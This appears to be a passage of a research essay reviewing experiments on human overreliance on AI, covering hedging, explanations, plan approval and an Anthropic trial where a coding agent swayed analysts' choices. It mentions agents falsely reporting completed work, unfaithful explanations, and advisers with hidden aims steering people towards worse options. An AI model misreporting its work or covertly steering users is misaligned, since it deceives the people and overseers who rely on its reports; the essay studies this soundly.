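The participants were not necessarily careless. With equal rewards and penalties, it makes sense to answer whenever one is more likely to be right than wrong, so someone who believed the model was usually right acted sensibly on a false belief. That belief would have been closer to the truth for a stronger model. GPT-5.5 and two others all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the rest. No one has tested whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually good.

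### Hedging as a remedy

Readers respond to expressions of doubt, but if a developer has agents hedge on every report, the hedge has a likelihood ratio of 1. Like a confidence of 60% on all ten bookings, it doesn't help Nadia judge today's ticket. At best it reflects the agent's average reliability, which a record of its past bookings would show more directly. Random hedges did make Kim's participants more accurate, but a caveat that appears on everything probably loses its effect. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that the major chatbots already warn users that they can make mistakes, and that people often accept wrong answers anyway.

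A hedge is informative only if it follows the model's internal confidence and that confidence follows accuracy. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, and its regular users could then learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new replies contradicted the sentence. They then averaged the confidence measurements for each hedge.

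Different hedges went with fairly similar levels of internal confidence, and the level for a given hedge varied between sets of questions. The models ranked expressions in a fairly stable order, but for most models this stability depended heavily on counting "no hedge" as an expression. When Liu and Cohan left it out, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for one model and from 0.86 to 0.39 for another. A reader can probably learn something from whether a model hedges, but not much from which hedge it uses. Yet Zhou's participants relied on some of these phrases far more than on others.

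Hedging is also the wrong remedy for many false reports of completed work. When an agent has not opened a file, there is no uncertainty for a hedge to express. "I believe I reviewed all the files" would mislead an operator almost as badly as "I reviewed all the files", because the operator needs to know which files the agent opened.

Developers can train agents to express doubt more accurately, even though training on human approval tends to penalise hedging. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent that carries out simulated household tasks and states its confidence at each step, rewarding it when that confidence matched the eventual outcome of the whole attempt. Expected calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed tasks as often as before.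 It learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but found it harder to tell successful and failed attempts at the same task apart. A booking agent trained this way might warn a user that it often gets overnight flights wrong, but still be unable to tell her whether it had got this one right.

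## What explanations do to people's judgement of an answer

An agent can also give reasons for its answer. Nadia's agent might have written that it chose the Thursday evening flight because it was direct, cost less than the others and would let her sleep on the way to her noon meeting. Examining these reasons might lead her to notice that a plane leaving Boston on Thursday evening cannot reach Lisbon by noon on Thursday. But she might also be so reassured to see reasons that she doesn't check them.

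An *explanation* here is any supporting detail that comes with an answer, whether or not it describes how the machine reached that answer. Designers have long proposed explanations as a remedy for overreliance because they expect people who see a bad reason to doubt the answer. To test this, researchers have to separate two effects that both look like trust.

### Readier to accept, or better at judging

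Suppose Nadia reviews many bookings. Her *hit rate* is the share of correct bookings she accepts. Her *false-alarm rate* is the share of wrong bookings she accepts, which is also her rate of overreliance. An explanation may raise both rates by making her more willing to accept any booking, or it may widen the gap between them by helping her tell correct bookings from wrong ones.

Psychologists measure the two effects with *signal detection theory*. Each booking gives Nadia an impression of how sound it is, and right bookings give a better impression on average. She accepts a booking if the impression is good enough. The distance between the average impressions of right and wrong bookings, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and it measures discrimination. Her *response bias*, written c, shows how strict her threshold is:

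d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.31) is about −0.5. A d′ of 0 means she cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and a negative c means she leans towards accepting answers. The formulas assume, as a convenient approximation, that the impressions follow bell curves of equal width.

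| Invented example | Right bookings accepted | Wrong bookings accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Explanation that only persuades | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Explanation that informs | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 |

With the persuasive explanation, Nadia accepts more answers, both correct and incorrect, but her ability to tell them apart does not change. The gap between her two acceptance rates still shrinks from 38 points to 34, which is why researchers convert the rates before subtracting. The AUROC, used earlier for stated probabilities, also measures this ability, but d′ can be calculated from accept-or-reject decisions alone.

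### Empty reasons

The idea that people will accept any reason comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. A researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first, giving each person either no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or a reason with no content ("because I have to make copies"). When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when given the real one and 93% when given the empty one. Psychologists call an empty reason *placebic*, after the placebo.

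The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counted 1,514 citations of this result, many of them unsceptical. But when Folkes (1984), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, sent people to photocopiers with similar requests, compliance depended on which reason they gave, so the people asked were evidently listening. Letting someone copy five pages is also only a small inconvenience, so people may have little reason to think about why she wants to.

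*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of empty explanations in software. Thirty people used a mock diet app to plan meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. The app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose it, compared with four of the ten who read an empty explanation and four of the ten who read a real one. Both kinds of explanation also raised most ratings of trust in the app.

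A difference of four people in ten could be luck (Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.09). The supposedly empty explanation was that the recommended meal would work best because an algorithm had chosen it. The reason has no content, but the promise of the best result does, and the four people who chose salad after reading it said they wanted the best result for the mother. The experiment also had no wrong answers, since salad is a defensible lunch, so it shows at most that explanations increase acceptance, and cannot show whether they affect how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

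### When the machine is no better than the person

Many early studies of explanations used tasks with right answers, but the machine was usually much better at them than the participants. Anything that makes people agree with such a machine more often will raise their score, so an explanation that only persuades them will appear to help. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI system that explained its answers. The system alone was right 87% of the time, so leaving the people out would have given the most accurate result.

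Bansal and colleagues chose questions that an AI system and its users answered about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants worked alone, others saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest saw both of these and an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words for a review and a short written argument for a logic question. Participants judging reviews earned a bonus if they scored above 90%, which they could not do by simply agreeing with the system.

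People were more accurate when they saw the system's recommendation and confidence, but no form of explanation significantly improved their accuracy further in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, they were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the system also highlighted the words behind its recommendation.

For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommendation made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two changes cancelled out in the overall scores. For book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% on the system's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues think this was because most people could see those mistakes unaided and learned to rely on the system less.

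The logic questions are the most like reading an agent's prose. One of the researchers wrote the arguments, basing those for the right options on a test-preparation book and making those for the wrong options equally terse and similar in tone. Participants therefore could not tell a good argument from a bad one by its style and had to follow the logic, which is nearly as much work as answering the question.

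Bansal's group also tried an "adaptive" explanation, which gave reasons for the system's second choice as well as its first whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the system less often then, as the researchers had hoped, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. Doubting a wrong recommendation helped only if they then found the right answer themselves.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

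Language models add reasons to their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of those reasons by giving 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The reply included a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The percentages below come from the paper, and the values of d′ and c are calculated from them.

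| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot test, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. The changes in d′ between rows are more informative than the values themselves.

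Explanations mainly changed response bias, making people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. People also rated explanations of right and wrong answers as almost equally good justifications (5.52 and 5.51 out of seven). When a wrong answer came with an explanation, people were more confident, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed the mistake, fell from 65% to 28%.

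Sources helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with right answers by six points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by ten. Most participants (189 of the 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, though people who click may be more careful anyway. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and a model that invents its sources would not offer the same protection.

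Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer, and none of the explanations for right answers did. In one of the three, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. People still agreed with these three answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the other wrong answers that came with an explanation. The contradictions occurred naturally, so differences between the questions could account for some of the gap.

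Contradictions help readers catch wrong answers because they are easy to find and tend to accompany errors. Better writing can remove the contradictions without correcting the answer. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training a model on human approval made it defend one answer consistently, and readers then accepted more of its mistakes.

### Exam problems that readers could not solve

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on problems that readers could follow but mostly could not solve. The problems were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The readers had finished high school, and there were 25 in each of five conditions. Each reader judged a model's answers to eight problems, four answered correctly and four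 incorrectly, and earned 25 cents per correct judgement.

The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a *reasoning trace*, before it answers. One group saw only the answer. The second also saw the full trace, and the third saw the answer with a summary of the trace in at most 250 words, similar to what the largest AI companies show their users. The fourth read an explanation arguing only that the answer was right, and the fifth read arguments for and against it.

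Palod and colleagues report the hit rate and the *precision*, which is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half of the answers were wrong, the false-alarm rate follows from these:

false-alarm rate = hit rate × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For the one-sided explanation, the hit rate is 75% and the precision is 56.2%, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 58%. The z values for the hit and false-alarm rates are 0.67 and 0.21. The sensitivity d′ is their difference, 0.46, and the criterion c is half their sum with the sign reversed, −0.44.

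| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 | 43.9% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

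All these readers were poor judges. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, a d′ of 0.58 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. But those who saw only the answer discriminated worse than those who saw any kind of explanation.

The one-sided explanation and the full trace also made people more willing to accept answers. Readers of the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but only 2 points more of the wrong ones. Readers of arguments for and against told right answers from wrong ones about as well as readers of the trace, and their bias toward accepting or rejecting answers was almost the same as that of people who saw no explanation. Both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, but trace readers accepted more answers, both right and wrong.

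Palod and colleagues draw two conclusions that their own figures do not support. They call traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", and say that only the two-sided explanation improves people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But that ability, measured by d′, was slightly higher with the trace than with the two-sided explanation. They also say that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust" compared with the bare answer, but the bare answer had the highest false trust of all.

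Part of the confusion comes from the measure, false trust, which is the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of *wrong* answers that are accepted. Accepting answers at random would give false trust of about 50% in this experiment, because half of the answers are wrong, and readers who saw only the answer were not far from that. A one-sided explanation can lower false trust even while people accept more wrong answers, if the number of right answers they accept rises by a larger proportion.

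The significance tests are too weak to establish either conclusion. Palod and colleagues compared each condition only with the two-sided explanation, so they never tested whether a trace or a one-sided explanation differs from no explanation. Two of their twelve comparisons of people's judgements reached the 5% level. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times higher with a one-sided explanation than with a two-sided one (p = 0.017), and the odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with the bare answer than with a two-sided explanation (p = 0.032). In a simpler comparison of percentages, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the two-sided explanation than with the bare answer, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. A rough calculation gives a standard error of about 0.26 for the difference between two values of d′, so even the largest difference in the table, 0.38, could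 be due to chance. The best-supported finding is that two-sided explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers than one-sided explanations did.

Two-sided arguments might work because it is harder to argue against a right answer. In the paper's example, R1 solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer listed only mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. When an answer is wrong, the argument against it may include a real mistake. A reader who notices this difference learns something about whether the answer is right, although Palod and colleagues did not test whether readers did this.

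A trace can also alert readers to a problem. In 43.5% of cases, readers said the trace had not helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted only 36% of these answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. This suggests that an unclear trace was a useful warning, but that a clear one was weak evidence that the answer was right.

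That may be why the summary improved discrimination less than the full trace did. For the integral, R1's trace includes the question of whether a certain rule is always valid and works through the proof, while the summary simply applies the rule. Tidying up the text removes signs of difficulty as well as clutter. This comparison is the experiment's closest to a test of fluency, and it suggests that polish can make text less informative without making it more persuasive. But the difference in d′ is no larger than its standard error, and the summary was also much shorter.

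### When it makes sense to accept more

How readily people should accept an agent's answers depends on how often the agent is right and how much harm mistakes do, so accepting more is not always a fault. In Palod's study, readers who had not been told that the model would fail so often accepted between 57% and 66% of its answers. Only 50% were right, so the extra acceptance moved their acceptance rate further from the share of correct answers.

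If 90% of the answers had been right instead, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, trace readers would have judged 73% of the answers correctly and readers of two-sided arguments 66%. Someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would have judged 90% correctly. Two-sided explanations would then be a poor choice, unless accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. Nadia might accept an agent's choice of restaurant without reading an explanation, but want to read the arguments against a non-refundable ticket before accepting it.

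The experiments provide limited evidence about fluent agents because they use agents that are often wrong, so that there are enough errors to study. At those error rates, almost any increase in acceptance counts as overtrust. When an agent rarely fails, the trust that its explanations bring may be warranted.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A *faithful* explanation gives the reasons that actually led to an answer. Palod's one-sided explanations were unfaithful by construction, because R1 produced the answers and another model, DeepSeek V3, was told to explain why each one was correct, even when it was wrong. Yet in 83% of cases, readers said V3's explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own trace.

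Even a model's reasoning trace may not reflect how it reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that models do not always act on the reasoning they write down, and that correct traces are only loosely correlated with correct answers. The traces of the medical agents that received false findings showed a similar mismatch.

Kim and colleagues generated their explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, regardless of which answer it was. If a system can argue equally well for any answer, its arguments are about as convincing for wrong answers as for right ones (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so they should not change a reader's mind. Readers need explanations that would have looked worse if the answer had been wrong.

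An unfaithful explanation can still be sound. If a model guesses the answer to an equation and then writes a valid proof, the proof shows that the answer is correct. Similarly, Nadia can accept today's ticket if the stated reasons are true and sufficient, even if the agent actually picked the first flight on the list. Faithfulness matters more when she is deciding whether to select "always allow", because she would then be relying on "I chose this flight because it was the cheapest" to predict future bookings. If price played no part in the choice, the explanation gives her no basis for that prediction.

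Designers may be tempted to prefer an attractive explanation to a faithful one. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, had people use a system that classified images and justified its choices. When the justifications made little sense to humans, participants underestimated the system's accuracy, however accurate it had been while they used it. A machine that works well for reasons people find strange will therefore get too little trust if its explanations are faithful. Its developer could raise that trust by showing more sensible reasons that the machine did not use, and users could not tell the difference.

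### Explanations that make checking cheap

In one set of experiments, explanations reduced people's overreliance on AI. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people overrely by choice, weighing the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will skip it and accept the answer. If the explanation makes checking much easier, they should check more and accept fewer mistakes.

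Researchers used mazes to test how explanations affect people's judgement of an answer, with 731 participants in total. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the system's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the system was wrong, the path went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. On the largest, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Following a coloured line until it hits a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size.

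Vasconcelos and colleagues then gave other participants the same path in words ("left, up, right, up…"). It contained the same information, including the illegal step through the wall, but a reader had to trace it across the maze with her finger, so to speak. These people accepted about as many wrong exits as people who had seen no path. The words did not make them *more* trusting, which counts against the idea that any explanation increases acceptance. (The researchers had deliberately kept the system impersonal and called its answers "suggestions", to limit the effect of trust.)

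At the other extreme, one version turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The group is tiny and the hint comes close to telling people that the answer is wrong, but the result shows that people will reject a machine's answer when its mistake is obvious.

Raising the reward for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, and the highlighted path still helped when people were paid. Palod's readers had 25 cents at stake on each judgement and still accepted about half of the wrong answers. A reward can make people willing to check an answer, but they also need a check they can carry out.

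In the maze system, every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A language model's argument for a wrong answer may contain no flaw that the reader can see, or may rest on a false statement that looks like any other. This difference largely explains why the maze results differ from the others. An explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones when wrong answers tend to leave a fault in the explanation and the reader can find that fault with less effort than it takes to check the answer directly. If either condition fails, an explanation can at most change how readily people accept answers.

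In Kim's experiment, the sources met both conditions for people who opened them, and the contradictions met both for people who noticed them. In Bansal's logic test, the arguments for wrong options contained faults, but finding one took about as much work as solving the problem. Palod's readers could not check the chemistry, though a confused trace or a weak objection gave some of them a hint.

Nadia's agent could meet both conditions in one line: "Leaves Boston Thursday 21:30, lands Lisbon Friday 09:00; your meeting is Thursday 12:00." This is less eloquent than a paragraph on fares and rest, but anyone can see from it that the flight lands after the meeting. If the agent had misread the date, the line would be just as concise but wrong, so Nadia also needs a link to the booking.

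## How people respond to an agent's plans and recommendations

Operators approve an agent's plan before the work starts and accept its recommendations while the work goes on. They can check an explanation of a finished booking against the ticket, but a proposed plan has no result to check yet. Nadia's agent began with a good plan for finding her flight, and she could not have learned from it that the agent would get the date wrong.

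### Good plans and flawed plans

Gaole He and colleagues tested how well people judge an agent's plans by having 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights between London and Amsterdam, and planning a week in Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. It turned each main step of its plan into a single action.

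About half of the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps, while the others had to use it as written. Within each half, some participants approved, corrected or replaced each action as the agent worked, and the others let it finish alone. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people. The researchers expected that editing a plan, which is similar to debugging a program, would make people more critical of it.

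At the planning stage, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome. The researchers graded the plans from 1 to 5 and counted a participant's trust as calibrated if it matched the grade:

calibrated = 1 if (yes and grade = 5) or (no and grade below 5); otherwise 0

The agent's original plans for the alarms, the flights and the trip to Japan received a grade of 5, and the other three received lower grades. Across the four groups, trust matched the grade 75% to 97% of the time on tasks with good plans, but only 3% to 27% of the time on tasks with flawed ones. Every group averaged 50% or 51%, so involving people did not improve the average. Someone who trusted every original plan would also have scored 50%, because half the plans were good.

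The participants who could not edit the plans all judged the same six, so their hit and false-alarm rates follow from the published figures. On average, they trusted 87% of the good plans and 87% of the flawed ones. In signal detection terms, d′ is 0, meaning they could not tell good plans from flawed ones, and c is about −1.1, meaning they were very ready to accept a plan.

A flawed plan does not always fail, however, and a good one does not always work. These are the results for the 63 people who neither edited the plan nor took part in carrying it out:

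| Task | Grade of plan | Trusted the plan | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit-card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Participants were asked about the outcome, so the measure sometimes scored their answers wrongly. Most attempts at the credit-card payment succeeded, so yes was the better answer, but the measure counted it as misplaced trust. The plan for Japan was perfect, like Nadia's, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not fit the request, and the measure still counted yes as good judgement. Even when judged by outcomes, though, participants' trust was poorly placed. They trusted the currency plan, which never worked, about as often as the flight plan, which almost always did.

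The currency plan also shows that a reader can miss a fault in a clearly written plan. The user wanted to make two exchanges, and the plan put both into one step. The step read well in English, but the agent performs only one action per step, so it made one exchange and skipped the other. A tutorial had covered this rule, but participants had to remember it to catch the fault, because reading the plan closely would not have been enough. Even after the agent had finished, 52% of this group trusted the result.

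He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people. That may be right, but they did not vary plausibility, and nobody saw the same flawed plan in clumsier words. The flawed plans were also all for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier. Risk probably doesn't explain the result, because participants who saw more risk in a task trusted its plan less (a correlation of −0.29), which should have lowered trust in the flawed plans. A bigger limitation is that the study used only three plans of each kind, which more participants would not fix. Participants also earned five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result but nothing for judging a plan correctly, so approving a flawed plan carried no direct penalty.

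Editing plans helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. The alarm plan was already perfect, and in the group that edited plans and then let the agent finish alone, its average grade fell to 4.3 and the success rate was 75%. Taking part in the execution helped most with the trip to Japan, where people could replace an unsuitable itinerary. Among those who had not edited the plan, it raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Involvement at both stages also took more mental effort, so an operator who reviews everything spends extra effort even on tasks where the agent needs no help.

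People who take part in an agent's work may not notice trouble either. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that attackers had supposedly compromised, and few noticed anything wrong.

### Choices with two good answers

A well-informed reader could have found the mistake in the currency plan, but many choices in skilled work have more than one reasonable option. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make these choices themselves. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested that assumption in a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of *causal inference*, the statistical study of what causes what.

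The analysts worked for about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A fictional farming cooperative offered its members an advisory service, and the analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to expand it or end it. On the way, they had to make four decisions:

- whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost;
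- whether to compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time, or to compare their levels and adjust for other differences;
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership;
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to large producers.

For each of these decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data unchanged and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

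Participants chose the agent's option on 86% of the four analytical decisions. Chance would have produced 50%, so the figure needs some interpretation. The researchers' own measure of the effect is the difference that the coin flip made to how often people chose a given option:

effect = P(choose A | agent favours A) − P(choose A | agent favours B)

This came to 72 percentage points. The two figures are consistent if the agent's preference determined 72% of the decisions and people made the other 28% as they would have anyway. Half of that 28%, or 14% of all decisions, would then have matched the coin flip by chance, bringing the total that matched to 86%.

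KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and that in 39% the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Many people may have had no opinion for the agent to change. When a participant had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the participant switched 60% of the time, 53 points more than when the agent agreed (about 7%). Because the agent so often spoke first, the 60% figure is probably based on a few dozen decisions at most, and it is less precise than the 86% figure.

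A good analyst changes her mind when she hears a good argument, so switching is not in itself a sign of weakness. In this trial, however, a coin flip determined which option the agent supported, so its support had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and gave no evidence about which option was better. The agent's arguments may still have contained useful information about farms and statistics.

The agent's preference had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). It also made people 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support, but this too could be chance (p = 0.110). By then the analysts had their estimates, which may have limited how much the agent could sway them. The trial also had less chance of detecting an effect on the final recommendation, because each person made only one, compared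 with four analytical decisions.

The agent could still influence the recommendation through the estimate. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a sensational Chinese account of the trial, reports that each analytical decision could move the estimate by several percentage points, while the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4% before expanding the service. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

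### How far the trial can be trusted

The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but according to KIberblick they did so only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering late gives weaker protection against researchers looking at the data and then choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. This hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, which would survive most reasonable analyses, and the researchers reported the two results suspiciously close to the significance threshold as not significant.

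The setting is a more serious limitation, because the study used only one task, with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. An agronomist would probably have had expectations about yield per hectare before the agent said anything.

Unlike ordinary agents, this one also had instructions to promote one side. But ordinary agents have preferences too. KIberblick reports that without an assigned side, the agent settled on the same five options in 91% of runs. It might argue for them less forcefully, and people might then follow it less often. But if analysts did follow it on 86% of decisions, and each decision were independent, 55% of them would make the same four choices (0.86⁴). If they decided by coin flip, about 6% would make any particular set of four choices.

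The participants' own accounts of their choices are harder to interpret. When the researchers asked them to justify what they had done, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Some may have been unaware that the agent had influenced them, but these results don't establish that. Someone who has to justify measuring yield per hectare will naturally give a reason for it without saying where she heard it. Some analysts would also have given the same reasons unaided, since there are only so many good arguments for yield per hectare.

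Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along". Either way, an employer who reads the justifications would learn little about the agent's part in the work. Experts can also be wrong about what influenced them when asked directly. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued properties after seeing manipulated listing prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the estate agents largely denied it, while the students admitted it.

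### Deference and error

The trial measures *deference*, which means adopting a choice because the agent favours it, whereas overreliance involves error. People can defer without making an error, as when an analyst lets the agent choose between two good statistical methods. They can also make an error without deferring, for example by independently picking a bad method. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that research on overreliance usually assumes there is a right answer, but the decisions in this trial didn't have one.

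So the analysts may not have done anything wrong. If both options are defensible, spending twenty minutes on the choice may waste an expert's time, and a tired manager who asks a competent colleague to "just pick one" is not overrelying on the colleague. The analysts may even have gained by listening to the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without.

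That comparison makes the agent look somewhat better than it is. Only eleven people worked without AI, and 新智元 says they chose to, so they may have differed from the others in skill or care. Still, the gap is large enough that an operator who saw it would have good reason to use the agent and some reason to take its advice seriously.

Even a defensible choice can decide the outcome. Suppose an average set of choices puts the productivity gain at 3.5%, and each of the four decisions moves the estimate up or down by one percentage point. There are then 16 possible analyses, all defensible. Five put the gain at 5.5% or more, which favours expanding the service, and five put it at 1.5% or less, which favours ending it. The other six give 3.5%, which is inside the range the board had named. Whoever makes the four decisions can therefore largely determine the advice, and a reviewer looking for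 mistakes would find none. Turner (2026) makes a similar point in *AI advice and expert judgment* about analyses that look sound but rest on judgement calls their author barely considered.

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, saw something like the invented example when it had an agent repeat statistical analyses many times. In one analysis, the agent's modelling choices changed the main result by up to 100%. In another, the agent estimated effects for individuals when it worked in the programming language R and for the population when it worked in Python. Neither choice was wrong, but the agent followed the most popular software library in each language instead of choosing based on the question. Nesta's analysts had also found that the data violated core assumptions of one model, but the agent didn't notice this in any run. An agent may therefore present some choices as defensible when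 they are not.

The harm in deferring to an agent therefore depends on what the choice affects and who ought to make it. If Nadia's agent picks between two equally good flights on Wednesday, she loses nothing by agreeing. The cooperative's board, however, hired an analyst partly to judge whether the service should be worth its cost to the average farm or to the average hectare, which is a question about whom the service is for. If she lets the agent decide this without noticing, the board gets an answer that nobody responsible to it has thought about.

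Records of who made each decision may not show how much the agent influenced it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent makes most of those about how to do it. But the analysts in the trial also made the decisions, in the sense that they approved them and could have chosen otherwise. This count can't show how many of the people's decisions would have changed if the agent had favoured the other option.

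People who defer to an agent can also make worse choices when it promotes a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle criticism at work. Each decision had one best option and three designed to be worse. Some people consulted a neutral AI adviser, and others consulted one with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. The adviser with the hidden aim moved preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points on the financial decisions and up to 20 on the emotional ones, yet more than three quarters of the people it advised called it helpful.

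These advisers were trying to mislead, whereas the agent in Anthropic's trial argued honestly. But in both experiments, people followed a preference that someone else had set. The analysts' choices were defensible because the researchers had offered the agent only defensible options, so the result doesn't show that the analysts would have resisted a bad one.

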